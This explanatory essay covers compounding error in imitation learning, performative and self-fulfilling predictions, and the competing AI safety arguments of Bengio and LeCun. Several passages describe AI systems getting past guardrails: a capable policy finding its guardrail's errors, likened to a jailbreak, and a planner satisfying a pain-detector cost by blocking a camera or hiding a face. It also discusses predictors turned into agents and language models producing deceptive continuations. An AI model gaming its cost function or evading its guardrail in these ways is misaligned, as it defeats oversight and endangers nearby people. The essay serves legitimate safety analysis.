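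If the information stays hidden, neither a larger model nor more recordings of the same kind will remove the bias. One remedy is to let the model act and then have the expert, who knows the hidden fact, say what she would have done at that point. Training on her answers teaches the model to treat its own past actions as interventions. This method requires an expert to be available during training. Ortega and colleagues described learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem.

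### How small errors add up

Self-delusion can affect a model that has learned its data perfectly. Real policies also make ordinary mistakes, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much these can cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result with its assumptions. A task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert reaches, the policy chooses a different action from hers with an average probability of ε. Then:

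total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + T²ε

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. If a mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The square comes from mistakes that the policy never recovers from. Suppose it gets the first step wrong 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes in situations that the expert reaches. Its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.1/100 = 0.001, so it would score 99.9% on an open-loop test. But if a wrong first step leads to a situation that appears in no demonstration, the policy may go wrong at every step from then on, for a total cost of 100. The expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the bound. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the steps, the expected extra cost would be about 5.

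Many real mistakes are less serious because the robot can recover from them. Suppose that a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and that ε now measures mistakes in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 5 and the same values of T and ε, the limit is 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5.

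It is hard to make ε small in those situations because the recordings do not contain them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, runs the policy, asks the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, adds her answers to the training data and trains the policy again. This resembles the remedy for self-delusion but has a different purpose. A policy that already predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger, but a policy that lacks information she has would still need her answers.

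### Exponential growth with continuous movements

The T²ε bound treats each action as either right or wrong. This makes sense for words or chess moves, but a robot arm almost never matches a demonstrated movement exactly. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 3 cm and the policy returns 3.001 cm, the action counts as wrong. The error rate ε is then close to 1, so the bound for a 100-step task is about 10,000, even though the total penalty can't exceed 100.

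Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured error by distance instead. They proved that it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, under the following conditions:

- States and actions are continuous quantities, such as positions and forces.
- The learner has only recordings of the expert. It cannot try out actions or question her, and it does not know exactly how the system responds to an action.
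- The expert always acts in the same way in the same state, and both her actions and the system's response change smoothly.
- The system is stable, both when left alone and under the expert's control, so the effect of one disturbance dies away exponentially.
- The learned policy is "simple". Its action depends only on the current state, its average action changes smoothly from state to state, and any randomness is the same in every state.

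Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of tasks that meet these conditions and that a policy can learn with a small error on the expert's own path. For any method that produces simple policies, the error during use on at least one of these tasks grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131. The theorem does not show that a task such as clearing a table behaves this way.

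They explain the idea with a simplified system in which x is the robot's deviation from its path:

next x = ±1.1 × x + correction

The value 1.1 is only an example. The learner does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. For a small deviation x, a smooth policy's correction is roughly k × x for some fixed number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on the sign. With k = −1.1, the policy removes the deviation at once if the sign is plus, but more than doubles it at every step if the sign is minus. The safest choice is k = 0, and even then the deviation grows by 10% a step. A deviation of 1 mm would grow to about 117 mm (1.1^50) after 50 steps, which would take one second for a robot that carries out 50 actions a second.

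In this simplified system, the deviation grows even if the robot does nothing. The theorem's result is more surprising because its systems would settle down if left alone. The demonstrations look the same in two systems that need different corrections, so a smooth policy that copies the demonstrations closely will make at least one of the two systems unstable.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that are unstable without control, such as a balancing humanoid. On some tasks with enough dimensions, the error can grow in proportion to 2^H, up to a ceiling, whatever policy the robot uses, including policies with memory or any form of randomness. But they also show that good data can prevent this exponential growth. If the demonstrations are spread smoothly around the expert's usual path, the expert stabilises the system, and the training error is small enough, then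 the error bound for ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H.

### What action chunks change

A policy that carries out action chunks does not count as simple, because partway through a chunk its action depends on an old observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking can remove the exponential growth in error. The proof assumes that the system is stable when left alone, and that the policy would stabilize the system in a simulation, which need not match reality. If the robot then carries out long enough chunks without feedback, its total error is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's path, however long the task.

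For example, suppose that any deviation shrinks by 10% a step when left alone, but that the policy overreacts to each new image and triples the deviation. If the policy receives an image at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 each time. With chunks of 11 steps, the factor is 3 × 0.9^11, or about 0.94 per chunk, so the deviation slowly disappears because the system has time to recover between the policy's reactions. Predicting a long chunk but carrying out only its first action would not help, because the policy would still react at every step.

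Robot arms often meet the stability condition if the policy returns target positions, since the servo pulls the arm towards each target. Where the system is unstable, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the demonstrations instead. While the expert controls the robot, a program adds small random disturbances to her actions but records the actions she intended, so the recordings include recoveries from small deviations. Some demonstrations should stay undisturbed, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones can drift from the normal path.

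In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (August 2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues disputed the usual explanations for the success of chunks. One explanation is that a robot using chunks makes fewer decisions, say 10 instead of 100, and so has fewer chances to go wrong. To test this, they used delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. If the number of decisions explained the success of chunks, a delayed policy should do no better than an ordinary one.

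The analysis assumes that the system responds predictably and that a small change in state or action causes at most an equally small change in the next state. Over H steps, an ordinary policy's error can then grow as 2^H. If the policy predicts actions in chunks of k steps, the bound is proportional to (k + 1)^(H/k), and a delayed policy that looks k steps back has the same bound. For H = 20 and k = 10, 2^H is about a million and (k + 1)^(H/k) is 11² = 121. The bound for the chunked and delayed policies requires them to predict the expert's later actions accurately from the older image. The older image helps because fewer errors had built up when it was taken, so it looks more like the demonstrations.

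Delayed policies did as well as chunks on some simulated tasks but not on others. The table gives success rates for 90 household tasks and for one difficult task, hanging up a tool.

| How the robot chooses its actions | 90 household tasks | Hanging up a tool |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current image | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| A chunk from one image | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from an older image | 94.0% | 51.6% |
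| One action from an image of random age | 93.6% | 71.8% |

Choosing the age of the image at random at each step recovered most of the missing performance. Lazzati and colleagues infer that a chunking policy works partly like an ensemble, a group of models whose errors tend to cancel out. The policy learns to predict the same action from images of many ages, and a robot that always uses one age doesn't use most of what the policy learned. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays worked as well as chunks or better.

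A demonstrator may habitually pause at a drawer handle before pulling, and the images during the pause all look alike. The current image alone therefore doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that uses an image from before the pause can predict when it will end.

These findings do not contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which gives conditions under which chunks are enough, but not ones under which a robot needs them. The experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies could no longer match chunks, so the older explanation, that chunks keep successive actions consistent, may still apply to fast robots. Both methods also have a safety drawback, because they reduce compounding error by making the robot slower to use new information. At 15 actions a second, a five-step delay lasts a third of a second.

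### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Like a robot's policy, a forecast about people can change what happens next, even if the model only produces a number. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely.

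Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. They assume that using the same model always leads to the same distribution. A model is performatively stable if no alternative model θ′ would do better on the data that its own use produces:

average loss of θ on D(θ) ≤ average loss of θ′ on D(θ), for every θ′

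Retraining a stable model on the new data it produces gives back the same model. Stability depends only on how models compare on that data, so people might still be better off with a different model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as their worked example, but the same formula can describe loans. Suppose that 70% of a group of applicants would default if the bank forecast a risk of 50%, and that each percentage point above 50 in the forecast raises the default rate by 0.2 points. The bank forecasts 70% and charges accordingly, and 74% default. It retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. After more rounds the model is stable at a forecast of 75%, and exactly 75% default. The forecast is now correct, but five in every 100 applicants default because the bank forecast 75% rather than 50%. The bank could not discover this by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

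Minimising the error over all possible models would make things worse for this group. The average squared error is lowest when the model forecasts a default rate of about 83%, which leads about 77% of the group to default. The forecast is too high, but it moves the default rate closer to 100%, where outcomes are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough (strong convexity), and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of later work, reports that repeated retraining has reached stability with neural networks too. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error instead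 of the lowest.

Robot policies fit the same framework. Ross and colleagues sought a policy with the lowest error in the situations that the policy itself produces. This is Perdomo and colleagues' objective, with situations in place of loan applicants.

### An accurate forecast that harms patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are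 the ones it would have helped.

The table shows an invented example with 100 patients in each group, in which radiotherapy makes no difference to patients with slow-growing tumours. The last column gives the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
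|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because those deaths widen the gap between the two groups. An engineer who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

In their proof, van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, the model changes the treatment of one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts. The theorem does not cover models with many features or hospitals whose earlier treatment varied from patient to patient. Simulations also produced such harmful forecasts with ordinary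 treatment effects.

Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted probabilities with actual rates, would reveal a change in this example, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But a helpful model can fail the same check. If a model predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack and doctors respond by prescribing a drug that lowers the risk to 20%, the prediction no longer matches the actual rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

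Retraining would hide the harm in the radiotherapy example. The new model would predict 70% and 30%, and the hospital would treat the same patients as before. The predictions would come true, so the model would be calibrated and performatively stable, but patients would keep dying for lack of treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a form of life support. If a model rules out ECMO for a group of patients because few of them survive, doctors may not notice when the technology improves enough to save them, since no one in the group receives it.

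Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what happens to patients. The strongest test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and compares how the two groups' patients fare.

### Where the type of model matters

None of these results depends on the type of model. The radiotherapy model could be a table of two numbers, and a far more sophisticated model would do the same harm if it led to the same treatment decisions. Self-delusion can also occur with either type of model. In the game with two boxes, a generative model would generate the prize every time, and a regression model trained to predict the average result would also predict the prize, because the recordings contain no other result. The T²ε bound holds for any policy with the stated error rate, however it produces its actions.

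The type of model does matter for whether errors grow exponentially in stable systems. A typical regression policy returns one action that varies smoothly with the state, so Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem covers it. A diffusion policy can fall outside the theorem because its randomness may differ from state to state. In a simulation of the theorem's difficult system, a diffusion policy did better than a regression policy, and using action chunks improved it further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a weaker result, that errors can still grow exponentially for many policies with varying randomness, but up to a lower ceiling.

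On this point, generative policies have a mathematical advantage, contrary to what someone who thinks of predictive models as safer might expect. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers policies with no randomness, so a regression policy that returns long enough chunks of actions can avoid exponential growth in error too. In an unstable system, recordings of the expert's normal path may not be enough for any policy, so an engineer would do better to collect demonstrations of recovery than to switch model types.

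## Arguments that predictive systems are safer, and the replies

Two Turing Award winners argue that prediction can make AI safer. Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that estimates how likely things are and has no goals of its own. Yann LeCun wants robots to use world models to predict the results of their actions and reject harmful actions before taking them. Bengio's argument is about systems that do not act and LeCun's is about systems that do, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

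### An AI that only answers questions

Long before chatbots became popular, researchers discussed question-answering AI, which they called an oracle, as a safer design. A related idea, tool AI, works like a route planner, which suggests a route and leaves a person to decide whether to drive it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that early work on oracles assumed a superintelligence already existed and tried to contain it. They would rather train an AI so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

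Bengio calls his design Scientist AI. The case for it comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and it has roughly this form:

1. An AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world.
2. An AI trained only to estimate probabilities has no goals.
3. The only thing it can do is output a probability.
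4. So it is safer than an AI trained to act.

If the argument is right, removing either an AI's goals or its ways to act would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and few ways to act, in case one protection fails.

The argument addresses only loss of control. A robot arm with no goal of its own can still crush a hand because its model misjudged a distance. The hypothetical radiotherapy model had no goals either, and patients died because doctors followed its forecasts. Even if Scientist AI succeeded completely, it would therefore address only part of a system's safety.

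### Whether training to predict creates goals

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By their definition, a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic penalty has no preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does. Suppose that 20% of a factory's pumps fail each year and that the classifier cannot tell the pumps apart. The usual penalty is lowest when the classifier forecasts a 20% risk for every pump. If failures count double, the penalty is lowest at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. This shows how a training objective can bias a forecast, though an engineer might want the extra caution and it hardly makes the classifier dangerous.

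A more serious worry is that an AI might be trained to be accurate over the long run. A traffic forecaster rewarded for its accuracy over the next year could score better if its forecasts kept drivers on the same few roads, because traffic would then be easier to predict. An AI could also score better by making forecasts that help cause what they predict.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to prevent this through consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training depends on what happens after people use a prediction. The system learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers may not choose between saved versions based on how well each performed after release. Two versions of the traffic forecaster that fit the old data equally well would get the same score, even if only one would herd drivers onto the same roads. Training would therefore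 neither favor nor eliminate the version that herds drivers.

Predicting human text creates a different problem, because the people who wrote the text had goals. If a story describes an employee hiding a mistake from her manager, the most accurate continuation may be a lie. If a user asks what a deceptive AI would write next, a more accurate prediction is also more convincing as a deception. Fornasiere and colleagues note that language models often behave like agents for this reason, even though predicting text involves no goal. In behaviour cloning, developers deliberately train a model to imitate an agent. A predictor can reproduce an agent's behaviour, including the harmful parts, without having that agent's goals.

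To avoid imitation, the developers of Scientist AI plan to change the training data. They would rewrite most sentences as records of what someone said, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat". Only things such as direct measurements, program outputs and proofs would appear as facts. In training, the system would have to explain why the person wrote the sentence, and to consider the possibility that they wrote it because the Earth really is flat. It would therefore learn to estimate the probability that a claim is true separately from the probability that someone would make it. Users would then ask their questions in the format reserved for facts.

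For many subjects, such as what people want, the data consist almost entirely of what people have said. Bengio and colleagues assume that the distinction will carry over to those subjects, but say experiments must test this assumption.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The main development of 2026 is a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. It concerns a predictor with a guardrail, which compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm would rise by more than a set amount. For example, if answering raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds rise by:

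ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −3.48 + 4.60 = 1.12

With a limit of 1, the system would not answer. But the predictor itself supplies these probabilities, so a predictor that underestimated harm could get past its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place. They prove that:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

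All possible predictors can be sorted into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when a network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem gives no protection.

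The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger in 40 separate answers, and a random predictor has a 10% chance of doing so each time. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 40 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single flaw causes all 40, the probability could be as high as 10%. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so a shared flaw is a realistic possibility.

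The reason for C is consequence invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Neither number is based on measurement, but the researchers propose experiments to test their assumptions.

The theorem also leaves out the most ordinary way for a robot to injure someone, which is a single honest mistake, such as one that makes it hit a person's hand. The theorem covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says the theorem does not cover one-off honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so if the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, a predictor could match the ideal reasoner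 perfectly and still approve the chemical's use.

An online critique, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, predicts that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents, meaning it would not do what people intended. It also predicts that the training method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might contain beliefs it cannot express in sentences, and its stated explanations would not reveal those beliefs.

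### Turning a predictor into an agent

The premise that a predictor can only output a probability stops being true when someone connects it to a machine. A short program could use the predictor much as V-JEPA 2's planner uses its world model. For each possible movement of the arm that clears the table, the program could use the predictor to estimate how likely the mug is to end up in the sink. It could then carry out the movement with the highest probability, so the whole system would pursue a goal even though the predictor still had none.

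A chess model that only rates moves becomes a chess player when a program plays its top-rated move, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. An inspector who saw only the model could not tell whether it was part of an agent.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed this conversion among the ways a user might misuse Scientist AI or accidentally turn it into an agent. By 2026, Bengio was planning to do it himself. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people want agents, and that his next step after a guardrail is to build an agent from the honest predictor. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled an earlier criticism that an oracle would be too easy to convert, Bengio answered that he hopes to preserve the safety guarantees during the conversion. LawZero says that it is still researching agents and that the theorem does not yet cover them.

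Bengio also explained that the conversion is difficult because neural networks always make some mistakes, and a policy much more capable than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He compared this to a jailbreak, in which a user finds a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safety training. He proposed that the predictor give a range as well as an estimate, and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. For example, suppose a guardrail allows actions with up to a 1% probability of harm. An action with an estimate of 0.5% would pass on the estimate alone, but the guardrail should reject it if the range is 0.1% to 4%. However, the range comes from the same predictor, so it could also be wrong.

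An oracle that advises scientists might stay disconnected from machinery, but a robot's model is of little use unless its output reaches the motors. The argument about goals therefore offers little reassurance about robots, except where a predictor that does not act itself checks what another model proposes.

### What a capable agent must contain

A predictor can become part of an agent, and a sufficiently capable agent must contain a predictor. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this under the following conditions:

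- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions to choose from, and faces rules that do not change.
- The agent always takes the same action when its history and goal are the same.
- For every goal made of up to n sub-goals, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

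For example, if the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. Let p be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate of p with an error of at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice. Suppose that a robot's grasp succeeds with probability 0.8, but the observer does not know this. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press the left button and then have at most 70 of 100 grasps succeed, or press the right button and then have more than 70 succeed. A capable robot presses the right button, because it will probably succeed about 80 times. The observer repeats the test with 71, 72 and so on. The best choice changes to the left button at 80, so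 the observer can infer that the probability of success is about 0.8.

These goals have 201 sub-goals each. With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to √(0.32/180), or about 0.04. With only two sub-goals, the limit is about 0.6, which is too loose to be useful. An agent that can reach long goals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent good only at reaching immediate goals need not reveal any such model. If it picks the better of two grasps, its choice does not show whether their success rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

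Many robot policies choose their actions at random, so this theorem does not apply to them directly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act at random and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. For random agents in fully observed environments, δ must be below 1/2. The limit on the error is looser, rising from about 0.04 to 0.07 in the grasping example, but it still shrinks towards zero as goals get longer. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. So a generative policy that is capable enough cannot avoid learning about its environment by acting at random.

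The theorems undermine the idea that predicting and acting are alternatives, since anyone who trains a general enough agent also trains a predictor. They do not show that every predictor is an agent. A table that lists the probability of every possible result of every action is a perfect world model, but it does not act. To act, it would need a goal, a way to search for actions and a connection to the world.

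### LeCun's argument for robots that plan

LeCun's argument begins with a robot that acts, so the objection that someone might connect the predictor to motors does not affect it. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he distinguished two ways to build an agent. One maps each situation directly to an action, and his slides, *World Models*, state that such a system cannot imagine what its actions will do. The other uses a world model to search for actions that will accomplish the task. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous". With an assumption about accuracy that the conclusion needs, the argument is:

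1. A robot that predicts the results of its actions can reject harmful ones before it moves, and a robot that maps situations directly to actions cannot.
2. Engineers can define harm as a cost that the robot has no way to change.
3. The predictions are accurate enough that plans with a low predicted cost do little harm.
4. So a robot that plans in this way is controllable and safe.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes the planner as a form of model predictive control. It looks for the sequence of actions that minimises:

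total cost = task cost(last predicted state) + sum of guardrail costs(every predicted state)

In the table-clearing example, the task cost could be the mug's distance from the sink, and the guardrail cost could rise when the gripper comes too close to a person. The planner adds the two costs, so a lower task cost can offset a higher guardrail cost. Suppose a short path has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 1, and a detour has a task cost of 4 and no guardrail cost. The totals are 3 and 4, so the planner takes the riskier short path. If engineers multiply the guardrail cost by 10, the totals become 12 and 4, and the planner takes the detour. They could also forbid any plan with a guardrail cost above zero, which seems closer to LeCun's 2026 description of actions "subject to safety guardrails".

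With this design, an engineer can add a new limit, such as a lower speed near children, without collecting the new demonstrations that a policy trained only to imitate would need. But LeCun's argument against generating actions directly is weaker than his argument for planning.

In his 2024 slides, he argues that language models cannot be made reliable because their errors accumulate. If each word or piece of a word has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of length n is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is about one in 22,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. In his 2026 slides, he mentions that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both require long correct outputs, so either e is extremely small or the models can correct their mistakes. The assumption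 of no recovery also made the T²ε bound too pessimistic for robots that can recover.

The theorem about capable agents also counts against the claim that a direct policy has no information about the consequences of its actions, because a policy that can reach varied long-term goals must contain that information. However, the theorem does not show that the policy uses the information to avoid harm, and many current robot policies may not be general enough for the theorem to apply. World action models generate a prediction together with an action, so they do not fit neatly into either of LeCun's two groups.

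LeCun also recommends abandoning generative models in favour of world models that predict summaries, but his safety argument does not require this. With enough time, a planner could calculate guardrail costs just as well from generated video. This might be easier, because an engineer can measure the distance between a gripper and a hand in a picture. With a summary made of thousands of unlabelled numbers, she would first have to train another network to estimate that distance, which would make its own errors. V-JEPA 2's robot trials do not resolve this question, because its planner had no guardrail cost.

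### When the prediction is wrong

The planner evaluates every objective on predicted states, so the guardrail protects a person only as well as the world model predicts where that person will be. Suppose the guardrail requires 5 cm of clearance, and the planner finds a path predicted to keep the gripper exactly 5 cm from someone's hand. That path satisfies the guardrail, but if the hand is 8 cm closer to the path than predicted, the gripper hits it.

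Searching through many plans makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose 1,000 short paths to the sink would each hit the hand, overlapping it by 1 cm, and the only safe path is a long detour. The model's errors in predicted clearance follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 cm. A short path gets past the guardrail if the model overestimates its clearance by at least 6 cm, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time.

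| Short paths considered | Expected number that wrongly pass | Probability that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 23 | Almost 100% |

If any short path passes, the planner chooses it over the longer detour. The robot then hits the hand, even though the guardrail correctly rejects about 977 of the 1,000 dangerous paths. The table assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, similar paths have similar errors, so the probability would rise more slowly, but a wider search would still find more of the model's mistakes. Bengio worries about the same problem in a policy that finds its guardrail's errors.

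LeCun acknowledged the difficulty in 2024, when he listed planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain among the problems to solve. His slides also suggest that a planner could consider several plausible futures and prepare for the worst one. For example, if the model's error never exceeds 8 cm, a robot that needs 5 cm of real clearance should require 13 cm of predicted clearance. On a crowded table, perhaps no path would have that much clearance, and the arm would have to wait. The method also fails if the true error can reach 12 cm. A filter outside the planner, with its own sensor, could catch some of these cases.

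In a later interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. He was talking about curiosity, and he recommended taking an uncertain action, observing the result and correcting the model, as babies do when they drop toys from a highchair to see them fall. But for a robot holding a glass next to a child, an uncertain prediction is a reason to wait. An engineer who wanted both curiosity and safety would have to restrict experiments to places where a mistake could not hurt anyone. Scientist AI avoids this conflict by design because it averages over competing explanations and never runs an experiment to choose between them.

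### Writing down what counts as harm

A perfect world model would not make a system safe if its guardrail cost function measured the wrong thing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that LeCun has not explained how to write cost functions that would make a highly capable AI kind or controllable. Some limits are easy to write, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from a person's hand. Byrnes's objection matters more for broad aims, such as not hurting people, because no sensor measures them directly.

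Suppose engineers train a network to recognise pain from faces and voices, and use its output as a guardrail cost. The cost will be low if nobody is in pain, but also if the camera points at the wall or the robot has put a box in front of someone's face. A planner that searches for low costs could find either of these last two solutions without anyone intending it. Making the cost impossible to change would not prevent this, because the robot would be minimising the cost the engineers wrote.

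*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, another writer's response to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might solve the problem. In his 2024 slides, LeCun does not address Byrnes's objection directly, but he proposes a general approach to aligning AI through trial and error, with tests in isolated environments. He argues that people already have experience designing objectives for others, because they make laws. He also writes that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. That may be true, but the problem with the robot and the box is a badly written cost function, not a desire to dominate.

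The comparison with law can also support the opposite conclusion. Bengio and colleagues use it to explain why specifying an AI's goals is so hard, since people put great effort into finding loopholes when they benefit from obeying the letter of a law and not its spirit. Legislators can close a loophole after someone has used it, and engineers can do the same before anyone gets hurt by testing a robot in isolation. But the tests reveal only the loopholes that the planner finds in the test environment, and it has many more plans to search through in a home with children.

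## Experiments comparing regression and generative robot policies

Researchers can test whether sampling matters by training the same network twice on the same demonstrations, once as a regression policy and once as a generative policy, which samples its actions. If the two robots perform equally well, we can infer little about what a robot will do from the label "generative".

### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

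The original argument for sampling concerns demonstrators who disagree. Suppose that half of them steer a robot past an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A regression policy has to give one answer, c, and its average squared error is:

½ × (c + 1)² + ½ × (c − 1)² = c² + 1

The error is smallest at c = 0, so a perfectly trained regression policy drives straight into the obstacle. A generative policy can return −1 half the time and +1 the other half, both of which are safe.

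*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used this argument when it introduced a policy that generates action chunks by removing noise. In its Push-T test, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can sometimes go round the block on either side. The new policy learned both routes and kept to one in each run. Two earlier methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. Over 15 tasks, the new policy improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9%, but it also used a different network, so the improvement might not have come from sampling. Hou and colleagues still give varied human demonstrations as the reason researchers have adopted generative policies.

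The two kinds of policy have similar training losses. If o is the observation, a the demonstrated action and π the policy, regression minimises:

average of (π(o) − a)²

Flow matching, the method that π0 uses, minimises:

average of (v(x, t, o) − (a − z))², where x = t × a + (1 − t) × z

Here v is the network, z is random noise, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated action), the reverse of its direction in the Fast-WAM formula. Unlike the regression network, the flow network also receives x, which during training contains partial information about what the demonstrator did.

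At t = 0, x is pure noise and contains no hint. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let It Be Simple* that the network's best prediction is then the average action minus the noise. A robot that generates its action in a single step therefore gets the average action, which is 0 again in the obstacle example.

The choice of side emerges over several steps. Suppose the network is perfectly trained and the starting noise is 0.3. With one step the result is 0, with two it is 0.29, and with ten it is 1.00. After a few small steps, the number is still slightly positive. In training, such numbers came more often from demonstrations on the right, so the network predicts a move to the right, and later steps push the number further that way. Starting noise of −0.3 would lead to −1.

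### The same network trained both ways

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of policy on 28 common benchmarks. They used π0 and three networks from earlier work on diffusion policies. To turn each network into a regression policy, they set z and t to zero and trained it to predict the action directly. The flow policies generated each action in nine steps.

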